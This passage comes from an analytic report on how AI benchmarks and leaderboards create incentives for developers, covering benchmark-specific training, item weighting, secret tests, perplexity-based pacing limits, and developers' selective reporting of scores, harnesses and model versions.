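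The department can solve the problem if an outside evaluator runs the tests and reports how many there were. If it can't observe the number, it may still be able to charge for each attempt. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Classification with Few Tests through Self-Selection*, study agents who know whether they are good or bad, may retake a test as often as they like and can hide their failures. Suppose good agents pass half the time and bad ones a quarter of the time, so they need two and four attempts on average. If acceptance is worth 100 and each attempt costs 30, a good agent expects to spend 60 and keeps trying until it passes, while a bad agent would expect to spend 120 and so never starts. Only good agents end up with a pass, so the principal makes no mistakes by accepting everyone who shows one.

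Zhang and colleagues prove that a principal who controls the fee can always separate good agents from bad ones in this way, however similar their chances of passing, and that no agent needs more than two tests under the most efficient policy. But the right fee depends on how much agents value acceptance. In the example, it must be between 25 and 50 for a prize worth 100. At a fee of 30 per attempt, a large developer that values a government contract at 200 would keep paying to test a bad model, while a small one that values the contract at 50 would not enter even with a good model.

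## How the choice of test changes what developers train for

A developer whose model fails a test can hide the result, try again, or train the model until it passes. The earlier models of test choice leave out this last option because they fix each product's quality before the firms choose their tests. Some training makes a model more useful to every buyer, but *benchmark-specific training* raises its score on one benchmark without a matching gain in general ability. A developer can do this without cheating by training the model on thousands of questions similar to those on the test.

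### A leaderboard as a contest

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study developers who compete for places on a leaderboard. Each has a model of fixed quality q and decides how much effort, e, to spend on benchmark-specific training. The model's score is v(q, e).

Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about this score function. With equal effort, a better model scores higher. More effort never lowers a score, but each extra unit helps less than the one before, and the score eventually levels off. Finally, a better model needs less effort to reach any given score, and this saving doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

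Rewards depend only on rank. The developer in first place receives R₁, the one in second place R₂, and so on. Each developer's effort e has a cost c(e) that rises at least in proportion to e. A department that buys a single model rewards only first place, while one that approves three suppliers rewards the top three equally.

The evaluator first announces the benchmark and its rules. The developers, who know the quality of one another's models, then simultaneously choose how much effort to make. The evaluator sees only the scores and wants the scores to rank the models by quality.

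### Why the contest may never settle

Suppose two developers want a contract worth 100 to each of them. The first has the better model, but the second could overtake it by spending just over 20 on benchmark-specific training, which is well worth it for a prize of 100. The first can then retake the lead by spending a little, the second can respond by spending more, and so on. Once the lead would cost the second developer more than 100, it does better to stop training altogether. The first then has no reason to train either, but as soon as it stops, the second can again take the lead for just over 20.

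No pair of fixed efforts is stable here, just as no fixed pair of tests was stable when firms chose their own. Chen and colleagues prove that a stable set of pure strategies exists only if, starting from no effort by anyone, no developer would gain more from overtaking the next model up than it would lose by making the effort. Nobody then trains specifically for the benchmark, and the leaderboard ranks the models correctly.

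A stable ranking must be correct. Suppose a worse model ranked above a better one. The worse model's developer must consider the higher place worth the extra effort. But the better model's developer could reach that score with the same extra effort or less, so it would also gain by moving up, and the ranking would not be stable. Once the order is correct, the developer in last place gets nothing for its effort and stops. The developer above it can then stay ahead without any effort, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top.

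Leaderboards are most likely to be unstable when scores are close together, because overtaking a rival then takes little effort. Scores are close on old benchmarks that all the leading models get almost entirely right, and on new ones so hard that every model does badly.

Chen and colleagues consider only pure strategies, but the two developers in the example could also choose their spending at random. In the mixed equilibrium, each spends nothing a fifth of the time. Otherwise the developer with the better model spends between 0 and 80, and its rival between 20 and 100, with all amounts in each range equally likely. The worse model wins 48 per cent of the time, so the leaderboard is hardly more useful to the department than a coin toss. The next table shows how this changes if overtaking becomes more expensive.

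| Cost of overtaking the better model | Chance that the worse model wins | Average combined spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% | 80 |
| 60 | 32% | 40 |
| 80 | 18% | 20 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

### Training every model before the test

An evaluator can increase the effort needed to overtake by giving every model the same benchmark-specific training before testing it. Chen and colleagues take this method, called *tune-before-test*, from earlier research and analyse its effect on incentives. If the evaluator supplies an amount T of common training, a developer that adds effort e gets a score of v(q, T + e). The common training uses up the easy gains, so further effort raises the score by less.

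The effect can be large even when T is small. Chen and colleagues fit curves in which the log-odds of a model's score rise in proportion to the logarithm of 1 + e, and better models have steeper curves. For the pair of models hardest to stabilise, they estimate that the worse model needs about 14 training steps to catch up without common training, and that the better model's curve is about three times as steep. If both curves have the same floor and ceiling, the effort needed to catch up grows roughly with the cube of the common training. After four common steps, the worse model would need about 1,800 more to catch up. That would deter its developer from trying if the higher place were worth 1,000 steps of effort.

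Their main case study uses Winogrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They took five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and used size as a stand-in for quality. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples and fitted a curve to its scores. According to these curves, 18 extra steps for one model would be enough to change the ranking without any common training, but it would take at least 384,668 extra steps after 3,000 common ones.

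The second figure is an extrapolation to a run more than a hundred times as long as any they carried out. It shows that overtaking becomes much harder, but the exact number depends on the curves keeping their shape. A large number of steps also doesn't always cost much. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, costs about $0.0002 an example for a model with four billion parameters. At that price, 384,668 steps would cost about $600. A developer would also need about three million suitable examples, which could be the greater obstacle, but a developer that wanted a government contract might well find the money.

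Common training also requires the evaluator to pay for training every model it tests, so Chen and colleagues recommend the smallest amount that removes the incentive to overtake. The evaluator needs training data for the task, but many current benchmarks supply only test questions. It must also be able to train the models, which commercial developers may not allow.

The test may then measure how well a model learns from examples instead of how good it was when delivered. This would suit a department that planned to fine-tune the model on its own grant applications, but not one that wanted to use it without further training. The theory also leaves out noisy scores and developers who are unsure how good their rivals are.

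An evaluator that runs several tests can also discourage manipulation by how it orders them. Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing Under Strategic Manipulation*, find that an evaluator that controls all the tests selects the most qualified candidates by giving demanding tests one after another in a fixed order. If it can communicate with candidates first and personalise their tests, it can select every qualified candidate.

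### What each test item rewards

Benchmark-specific training is wasteful when the benchmark measures something few people need, but it may be worthwhile if the items test useful abilities. The evaluator therefore also has to decide what to reward. Most benchmarks weight every item equally. Haupt and colleagues ask how much each item should count, treating a benchmark as a contract that pays a developer for its performance on many tasks.

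Suppose an item has weight v in the total score. Effort a raises performance on the item by Aa and costs the developer ½Ca². The developer gains vAa from the higher score, so it chooses a = vA/C. Performance on the item then rises by vx, where x = A²/C is the item's *improvability*, and the effort costs the developer ½v²x.

The result also depends on luck, since two training runs with the same budget can turn out differently. If the result has variance s and the developer's dislike of risk is r, the risk costs it ½rv²s. If society values each unit of performance at w, the net benefit is

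wvx − ½v²x − ½rv²s,

which is greatest when

v = wx/(x + rs).

If a test item's score has no noise, the item's weight should equal its value to society. A noisy item should count for less, especially if its score is hard to improve, because rewarding it exposes the developer to risk and produces little progress.

Equal weights can waste much of the benefit. Suppose two items each have x = 1 and rs = 1, but only the first has value to society (w = 1). The best weights are 0.5 and 0, which give a net benefit of 0.25. If the weights must be equal, the best choice is 0.25 each, which halves the net benefit because the developer spends as much effort on the useless item as on the useful one.

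When the same training improves several items, their weights have to be calculated together. Haupt and colleagues' general solution is v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where v is now the list of weights, w is the list of values, M measures how much effort on one item also improves the others, and Σ measures the noise.

They measured the three properties separately for the items in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks, but did not calculate a full set of weights for any real benchmark.

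For value to society, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how far they wanted AI to automate particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model linked each test item to five kinds of work, and people checked its judgments. For improvability, they compared versions of a four-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of pretraining (learning to predict text), fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for good answers). For variance, they compared eight copies of a smaller model that differed only in the random choices made during training.

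Few of the items matched what workers wanted. Weighted by strength, 6 per cent of the links from items to work were to work in which people welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant, and between 27 and 29 per cent were to work in which they wanted little or no AI. Among the 317 items Haupt and colleagues compared, each of the 52 mathematics items scored lower on both measures of workers' wishes than at least one general-knowledge item.

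The cost of improving a model's performance also differed widely between items. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of them, reinforcement learning on 35 per cent and pretraining on 14 per cent. Items best improved through pretraining typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those best improved through fine-tuning. Noise varied too. Even after an adjustment for difficulty, items in HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks models to choose the most plausible ending to a passage, were about three times as noisy as those in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU.

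The cost figures support the concern that equal weights encourage developers to work on whatever fine-tuning can fix cheaply. This is an inference from the model, since the audit did not observe any developer's decisions. The systems it used were also far smaller than the leading ones. The result on mathematics depends heavily on whose wishes count. Haupt and colleagues counted only workers' wishes, and acknowledge that this leaves out consumers, students and scientific users, some of whom may care a great deal about mathematics.

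### Abilities that the evaluator cannot test

Weighting test items better doesn't help with an ability that no item tests. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose that an evaluator with such gaps keep its list of tests secret and pick from it at random, to encourage developers to train for everything that matters.

Suppose the department needs coding, writing and translation equally, but its evaluator has tests only for coding and writing. If the evaluator publishes this list, a developer that wants a high score will put nothing into translation. Truong and colleagues prove that an evaluator that lacks tests for some of the skills needed cannot guarantee the best outcome with any fixed, published set of tests. If the list is secret, a developer that thinks all three skills are equally likely to be tested will train for all three,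 even though the evaluator has no test for translation.

The method relies on the developer overestimating what the evaluator can test, and a developer that sees many tests, none of them on translation, will start to doubt that translation is on the list. In the next table, performance on each skill is the square root of its share of training. The developer gives its initial belief the same weight as 30 observed tests, and half the tests it then sees are on coding and half on writing.

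| What the developer has seen | Its estimate of the chance that a test is on translation | Share of training for translation | Average performance on the three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 33% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 30 tests | 17% | 7% | 0.54 |
| 270 tests | 3% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| The full list | 0% | 0% | 0.47 |

The evaluator can slow this down by using fewer tests in each round, but the scores then become noisier. An average over k tests has a variance of roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of a model's scores across tests. With only one test a round, the ranking could change from month to month by chance.

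A more lasting remedy is to fill the gaps in the tests. An evaluator might find them through users' reports of failures or a systematic review of what its tests cover. The faster it fills them, the more tests it can reveal, because what the developer has learned soon goes out of date. When correction is already fast, an evaluator that corrects four times as quickly should use about twice as many tests per round.

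Truong and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 400 tasks that drew on eight skills, which they derived from the results of 48 test-takers on the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The evaluator knew about only four of the skills. When it never corrected its list, the developer's training moved steadily further from what society needed, and faster when the evaluator used more tests per round. When the evaluator corrected 10 or 20 per cent of its distribution of tests each round, the gap peaked and then shrank. The worst results came from revealing many tests and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues consider the default for many benchmarks. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 in five years.

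The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the exercise cannot show how real companies would respond. Keeping the tests secret also makes them harder for outsiders to check, and it doesn't help with abilities that the developer doesn't know about.

### When private items reward the wrong ability

A second simulation, by an overlapping group of researchers, suggests that private items can also make some scores more misleading. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) modelled a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of users over 40 monthly rounds. Language models made the decisions of developers, funders and a regulator in ten runs for each set-up, and simple rules made them in another 50. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs were closest to what the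 benchmark tested.

With language models making the decisions, the gap narrowed on ten benchmarks and widened on three when every benchmark switched from public to private items. The three tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With simple rules instead of language models, the gap widened on the same three and one other.

The gap widens because the private items in the simulation weight the underlying abilities slightly differently. The clinical benchmark mainly tests knowledge, but the 13 benchmarks together reward reasoning more, so developers' models become better at reasoning than at knowledge. The private clinical items then shift some of the weight from knowledge to reasoning. Suppose a model's ability is 0.8 in reasoning and 0.6 in knowledge. If the public items weight knowledge at 65 per cent and reasoning at 35 per cent, it scores 0.67. If the private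 items weight them equally, it scores 0.70. Users are no more satisfied than before, so the gap widens by 0.03.

In this example, the score changes although the model does not, and most of the effect in the simulation arose in the same way. Dave and colleagues scored the models from the rule-based runs with both sets of weights, and the change in weights alone accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the change in the gap. The simulation is therefore weak evidence on whether private tests lead developers to train more broadly, as Truong and colleagues expect. Developers run by language models may respond more, because they can reason about what the hidden items reward, but this analysis did not cover them.

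Dave and colleagues set the weights by hand and describe their results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. When they kept items private but gave them the same weights as the public ones, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. An evaluator that uses private items should therefore check that they test the mix of abilities stated in the published description.

### How exaggeration can raise investment

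Although the principal in all these models would like scores to reflect quality more closely, poor information can sometimes lead firms to make better products. *Competing for Capital* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2017) shows this with two firms that invest in quality before they report on it.

Each firm chooses the probability p that its product will be good, at a cost of p²/2. The principal can see p, but not whether the product turned out to be good. Winning is worth 1 to a firm, and a good product is worth 1 to the principal.

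If both firms report truthfully, a firm that invests p against a rival that invests p′ wins with probability ½ + ½(p − p′). Raising p increases the firm's expected reward at a rate of ½ and its cost at a rate of p, so the firm chooses p = ½. The principal gets a good product unless both products are bad, which happens with probability ¼, so its expected payoff is ¾.

Now suppose both firms always claim that their product is good. The principal ignores the claims and selects the firm that invested more. Since even a slightly larger investment wins the contract, the firms outbid each other until both choose p = 1. The principal always gets a good product, so its payoff rises to 1.

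This improvement lowers each firm's expected payoff from ⅜ to zero. As a result, the three parties' combined payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.

In the main version of the model, firms choose how strictly an auditor will check their reports. They invest heavily and choose complete honesty when quality costs little, but leave themselves some room to exaggerate when it costs a lot. A favourable report is more believable from a firm that has invested more, so the freedom to exaggerate makes investment more valuable. When firms have this freedom, the principal does better than it would by checking every report, even if checking were free.

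The opposite happens in the contest that Chen and colleagues describe, because the two models make different assumptions about effort. One assumes that effort improves the product and is visible to everyone, while the other assumes that it improves only the score and is hidden from the evaluator. AI developers do both kinds of work. A department may know roughly how much a company spends on computing, but it is unlikely to know how much of that goes into general ability. If it relied on total spending instead of test results, it might encourage developers to spend more without improving their AI models.

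### Perplexity as a limit on capability

When a measurement determines whether developers must slow down, their incentive reverses, and they want to keep the measured figure within the limit while making their models as capable as possible. An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 centred on this problem.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use *perplexity* to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values mean better prediction. A model that gives each next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The logarithm of perplexity is called *pretraining loss*. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains that developers would agree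 on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

One advantage of pretraining loss is that it has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica reports that Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement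 learning, which brings its own difficulties in making models behave as intended. Developers could also use the delay to find better ways of training models.

Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on pretraining loss set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

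Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar pattern in openly available models. Reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because the estimate comes from a period without a limit. Under a limit, developers would have more reason to improve their models in other ways.

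Perplexity could be simple to game. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would make it look weaker than it was. Comparing companies is also difficult even when nobody games the measure, since Mowshowitz notes that perplexity depends on the data and on how each model divides text into units.

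Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including that companies are hard to compare and that progress also happens outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity alone would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing development, and would include it only as one measure among several. Kaplan offered to work with other developers on shared measures.

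## What AI developers report and whether it flatters them

When an AI developer announces a model, it decides which benchmark scores to show, how to set up the tests, and which version of the model to test. Any of these choices can make the model look better than it is, but each can also have an innocent explanation. The department needs to know how often such choices would lead it to buy the worse model.

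### Which benchmarks developers show

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. It collects the benchmarks named in press releases and company blogs announcing the models, but leaves out technical documents. The announcements of 112 models highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they highlighted 231 different ones. Of these, 146 (63.2 per cent) were highlighted by only one developer, and 89 (38.5 per cent) for only one model.

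The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from a US school mathematics competition, and it appeared in only 46.8 per cent of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5 per cent and the fifteenth in 16 per cent. If developers had chosen benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both have included AIME 2025 about 22 per cent of the time.

When developers report different benchmarks, their models are hard to compare, but this doesn't prove that the developers pick flattering results. Suppose one developer reports 84 per cent on one coding benchmark and its rival reports 71 per cent on another. The department can't tell which model is better unless it knows how hard the two benchmarks are. Each developer may have run ten benchmarks and reported its best result, or each may have reported the benchmark closest to its customers' work. The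 announcements could look the same either way, so the department would need the scores that the developers left out to tell which happened.

Some of the variety is justified. The study covers models that generate text, code, images, audio or video, and no single benchmark suits them all. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, and 71.9 per cent of those highlighted in 2025 were at most about three years old. A developer may also have published more scores in the technical documents that the study left out.

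Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements presented it as a coding benchmark. The developer xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A department that looked only at scores listed under "coding" would miss some relevant ones.

Outside testers rarely provide a second result to check against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public results for 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. That party could be an independent tester, so the figure is not the share of results that developers report about themselves.

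In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold. The threshold doesn't allow for sampling error, and a disagreement doesn't show whose score was too high. It is also hard to find out why scores disagree, because few of the basic settings needed to repeat the tests are published. For 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers had published none of these settings and outsiders had published 16.6 per cent of them.

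### How much the choice of benchmark can flatter

In late 2026, either OpenAI or Anthropic could have written an accurate announcement in which its own model won every comparison, by choosing which tests to report. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra led on a test of building interactive 3D scenes (1318 points to 1271) and an early version of a robotics test (79 to 75), and came first on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 did better on physics reasoning, factual knowledge and a broad test of expert questions.

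Switching benchmarks makes less difference across a wider range of models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. The capability benchmarks ranked the models similarly, and two with different stated purposes, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as two with the same purpose. The developer of a weak model would therefore gain little by reporting its reasoning score instead of its knowledge score.

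Developers have more to gain from choosing which benchmarks to report when their models are close in ability. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of general ability and a separate component that is specific to the benchmark and has a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.92. Among leading models, where that standard deviation might be only 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.31. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so its correlations probably overstate how well benchmarks agree about two models on a department's shortlist.

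Safety benchmarks leave more room for choice, because even those with the same stated purpose often rank models differently. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so a good score may mainly show that a model reasons well. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. However, Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source of 0.8 per cent of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 per cent on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

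Faulty questions add to the differences between benchmarks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI system to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The system flagged 25.7 per cent of the tasks as having major faults, such as wrong answers or missing instructions, and removing faulty tasks changed the ranking of models. The system makes mistakes, but in one benchmark it found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had identified separately.

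Known faults in a benchmark don't seem to stop developers from reporting results on it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

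### Which set-up developers use

A model's score also depends on the *harness*, the software that runs it during the test. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, puts models into unfamiliar games where they must work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, describes the two harnesses it uses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the developer built for its own model. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

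In November 2026, the choice between the two harnesses determined which leading model came first. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gives Claude's score on the standard harness in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude at 97.7 per cent without naming the harness, which is probably the adapted one because Claude's standard score was much lower.

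| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Claude was almost 9 points ahead on the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2 points ahead on the adapted one. A department that compared OpenAI's adapted score with Claude's standard score would see a 21-point lead for OpenAI, though neither harness shows such a lead when both models are tested on it.

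This doesn't make the adapted score misleading in itself. A department that used the model through OpenAI's own interface, with the same features switched on, could expect results closer to the adapted score. One that connected several companies' models to its own simple software might get results closer to the standard score. ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things and reports both scores.

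The results for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much the harness can affect a model's results. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear below with the approximate cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
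| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The model scored higher with the adapted harness and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapted runs cost less at every effort level, so higher spending on computing doesn't explain the better scores. In games the model solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the adapted one.

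When OpenAI released the model in September, it put the score of 99.9 per cent at the top of its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize published both scores the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, so a buyer who checked could find the lower one. Earlier results were not directly comparable. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2 per cent in July, then the highest score on the benchmark, but ARC Prize had time to run it at only one level of effort. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness rose 8 points between high and maximum effort, so the level of effort can also affect results.

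OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about the harness that summer, after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official test. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the test used a generic harness, whereas commercial developers adapt theirs to each model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

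They also disagreed about whether the official test had used an older interface for OpenAI's model, without features that Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, the standard harness was not fully neutral. The same software can suit one model better than another, so a principal that sets the harness itself may still not get a fair comparison.

Smaller differences in set-up can matter when scores are close. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan describes how OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024 with a score of 88.7 per cent on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. GPT-4o had written out its reasoning before answering, which its rivals had not done. Tested the same way as they were, it scored 87.2 per cent. The caption mentioned GPT-4o's method but didn't make clear that the other models hadn't used it. The 1.5-point difference was nearly four times the lead that Anthropic had reported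 for Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 earlier that year.

### Which version developers submit

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only one score. The best-known evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into chess-style ratings. LMArena let developers test unreleased models privately before deciding which to release.

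In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They argued that developers could raise their ratings by picking the best of many noisy results. To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one model, and the ratings differed by 17 points. Ratings for two different versions of a larger model differed by 38 points.

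These gaps are small in terms of votes. On a chess-style scale, a model 17 points ahead of its rival should win about 52 per cent of the votes between them, and one 38 points ahead about 55 per cent. But leading models are often so close that a few points change their order. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points, which corresponds to 64 per cent of the votes.

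LMArena replied that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck. It also said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that a developer wasn't treated unfairly just because another chose to submit more models.

The first objection matters for a buyer, who benefits if a developer tests ten versions and releases the one that people like best. Part of that version's advantage is real, and the rest comes from noise. The 17-point gap between the two identical copies suggests that the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of roughly 12 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then gain about 24 points on average, equivalent to 53 to 54 per cent of the votes against another copy. One pair is weak evidence for the size of the noise, but the estimate is well below the 100 points in the simulation. The false gain would also shrink as people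 voted on the released model, provided LMArena didn't carry over the votes that had led the developer to choose it.

Developers who test privately may gain a second advantage, because they see what people ask and can train on it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the leaderboard, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third.

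When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. But the rated model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and Meta had released a different one. Meta had labelled the rated version as experimental, but many readers assumed the rating was for the released model. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked around 32nd.

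LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also said it would update its own policies to prevent similar confusion. The high rating may have been accurate, but it belonged to a model that buyers could not get, so noise had little to do with this case. A department can avoid this problem by insisting that the tested version be the one it will receive.

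Developers also choose which version of a rival's model to compare with their own. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with the original GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. Anthropic had a reasonable excuse, because OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores. It also noted in a footnote that other researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan still thought from experience that Claude was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time, so the outdated comparison may have led readers to the right conclusion.

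### Checking developers' scores against independent ones

These cases show that developers can flatter their models, but not that they usually do. To check for exaggeration, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the developers' reported scores. The last column below, calculated from Epoch AI's standard errors, shows the smallest difference that would be statistically significant for each model.

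| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
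| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences is significant, and both sets of scores rank the eight models in the same order. A department choosing between any two of these models would have made the same choice whether it relied on the reported scores or Epoch AI's.

The test could easily have missed a small exaggeration by one developer, since a difference of less than about 4 points would not be significant for any of the models. Combining the models makes the test more sensitive. Excluding Mistral, which had not published a score and had instead endorsed an outside tester's result, the developers' scores are on average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's. The standard error is about 1 point, so this difference could easily be chance. An average exaggeration of 3 points would probably have shown up. This calculation ignores noise in the developers' own scores, which would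 make the test less sensitive.

The comparison covers one benchmark and checks only whether published scores are accurate, not why developers published them. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score passed Epoch AI's check, but Meta had advertised the leaderboard rating of another version of the model in the same announcement. ARC Prize confirmed both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, so checking their accuracy would not have shown a department which score to use.

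Ho and colleagues ran a broader test using the single capability scale they had fitted to many benchmarks. If developers train for the benchmarks they report, or report only the ones that suit them, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. They compared nine benchmarks for which at least one of eight major developers had reported a score with ten for which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder.

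On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. Leading models usually improve by 0.55 units a year, so this equals about two and a half months of progress. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and compared them. The random groups differed by at least as much in 22 per cent of cases on average (10 to 37 per cent, depending on which benchmark was used to fix the scale), so the result is not statistically significant.

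The test could also have missed a larger effect. If differences between random groups follow a bell curve, these percentages imply that the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so the test could have missed an advantage large enough to lift the tenth model to first place.

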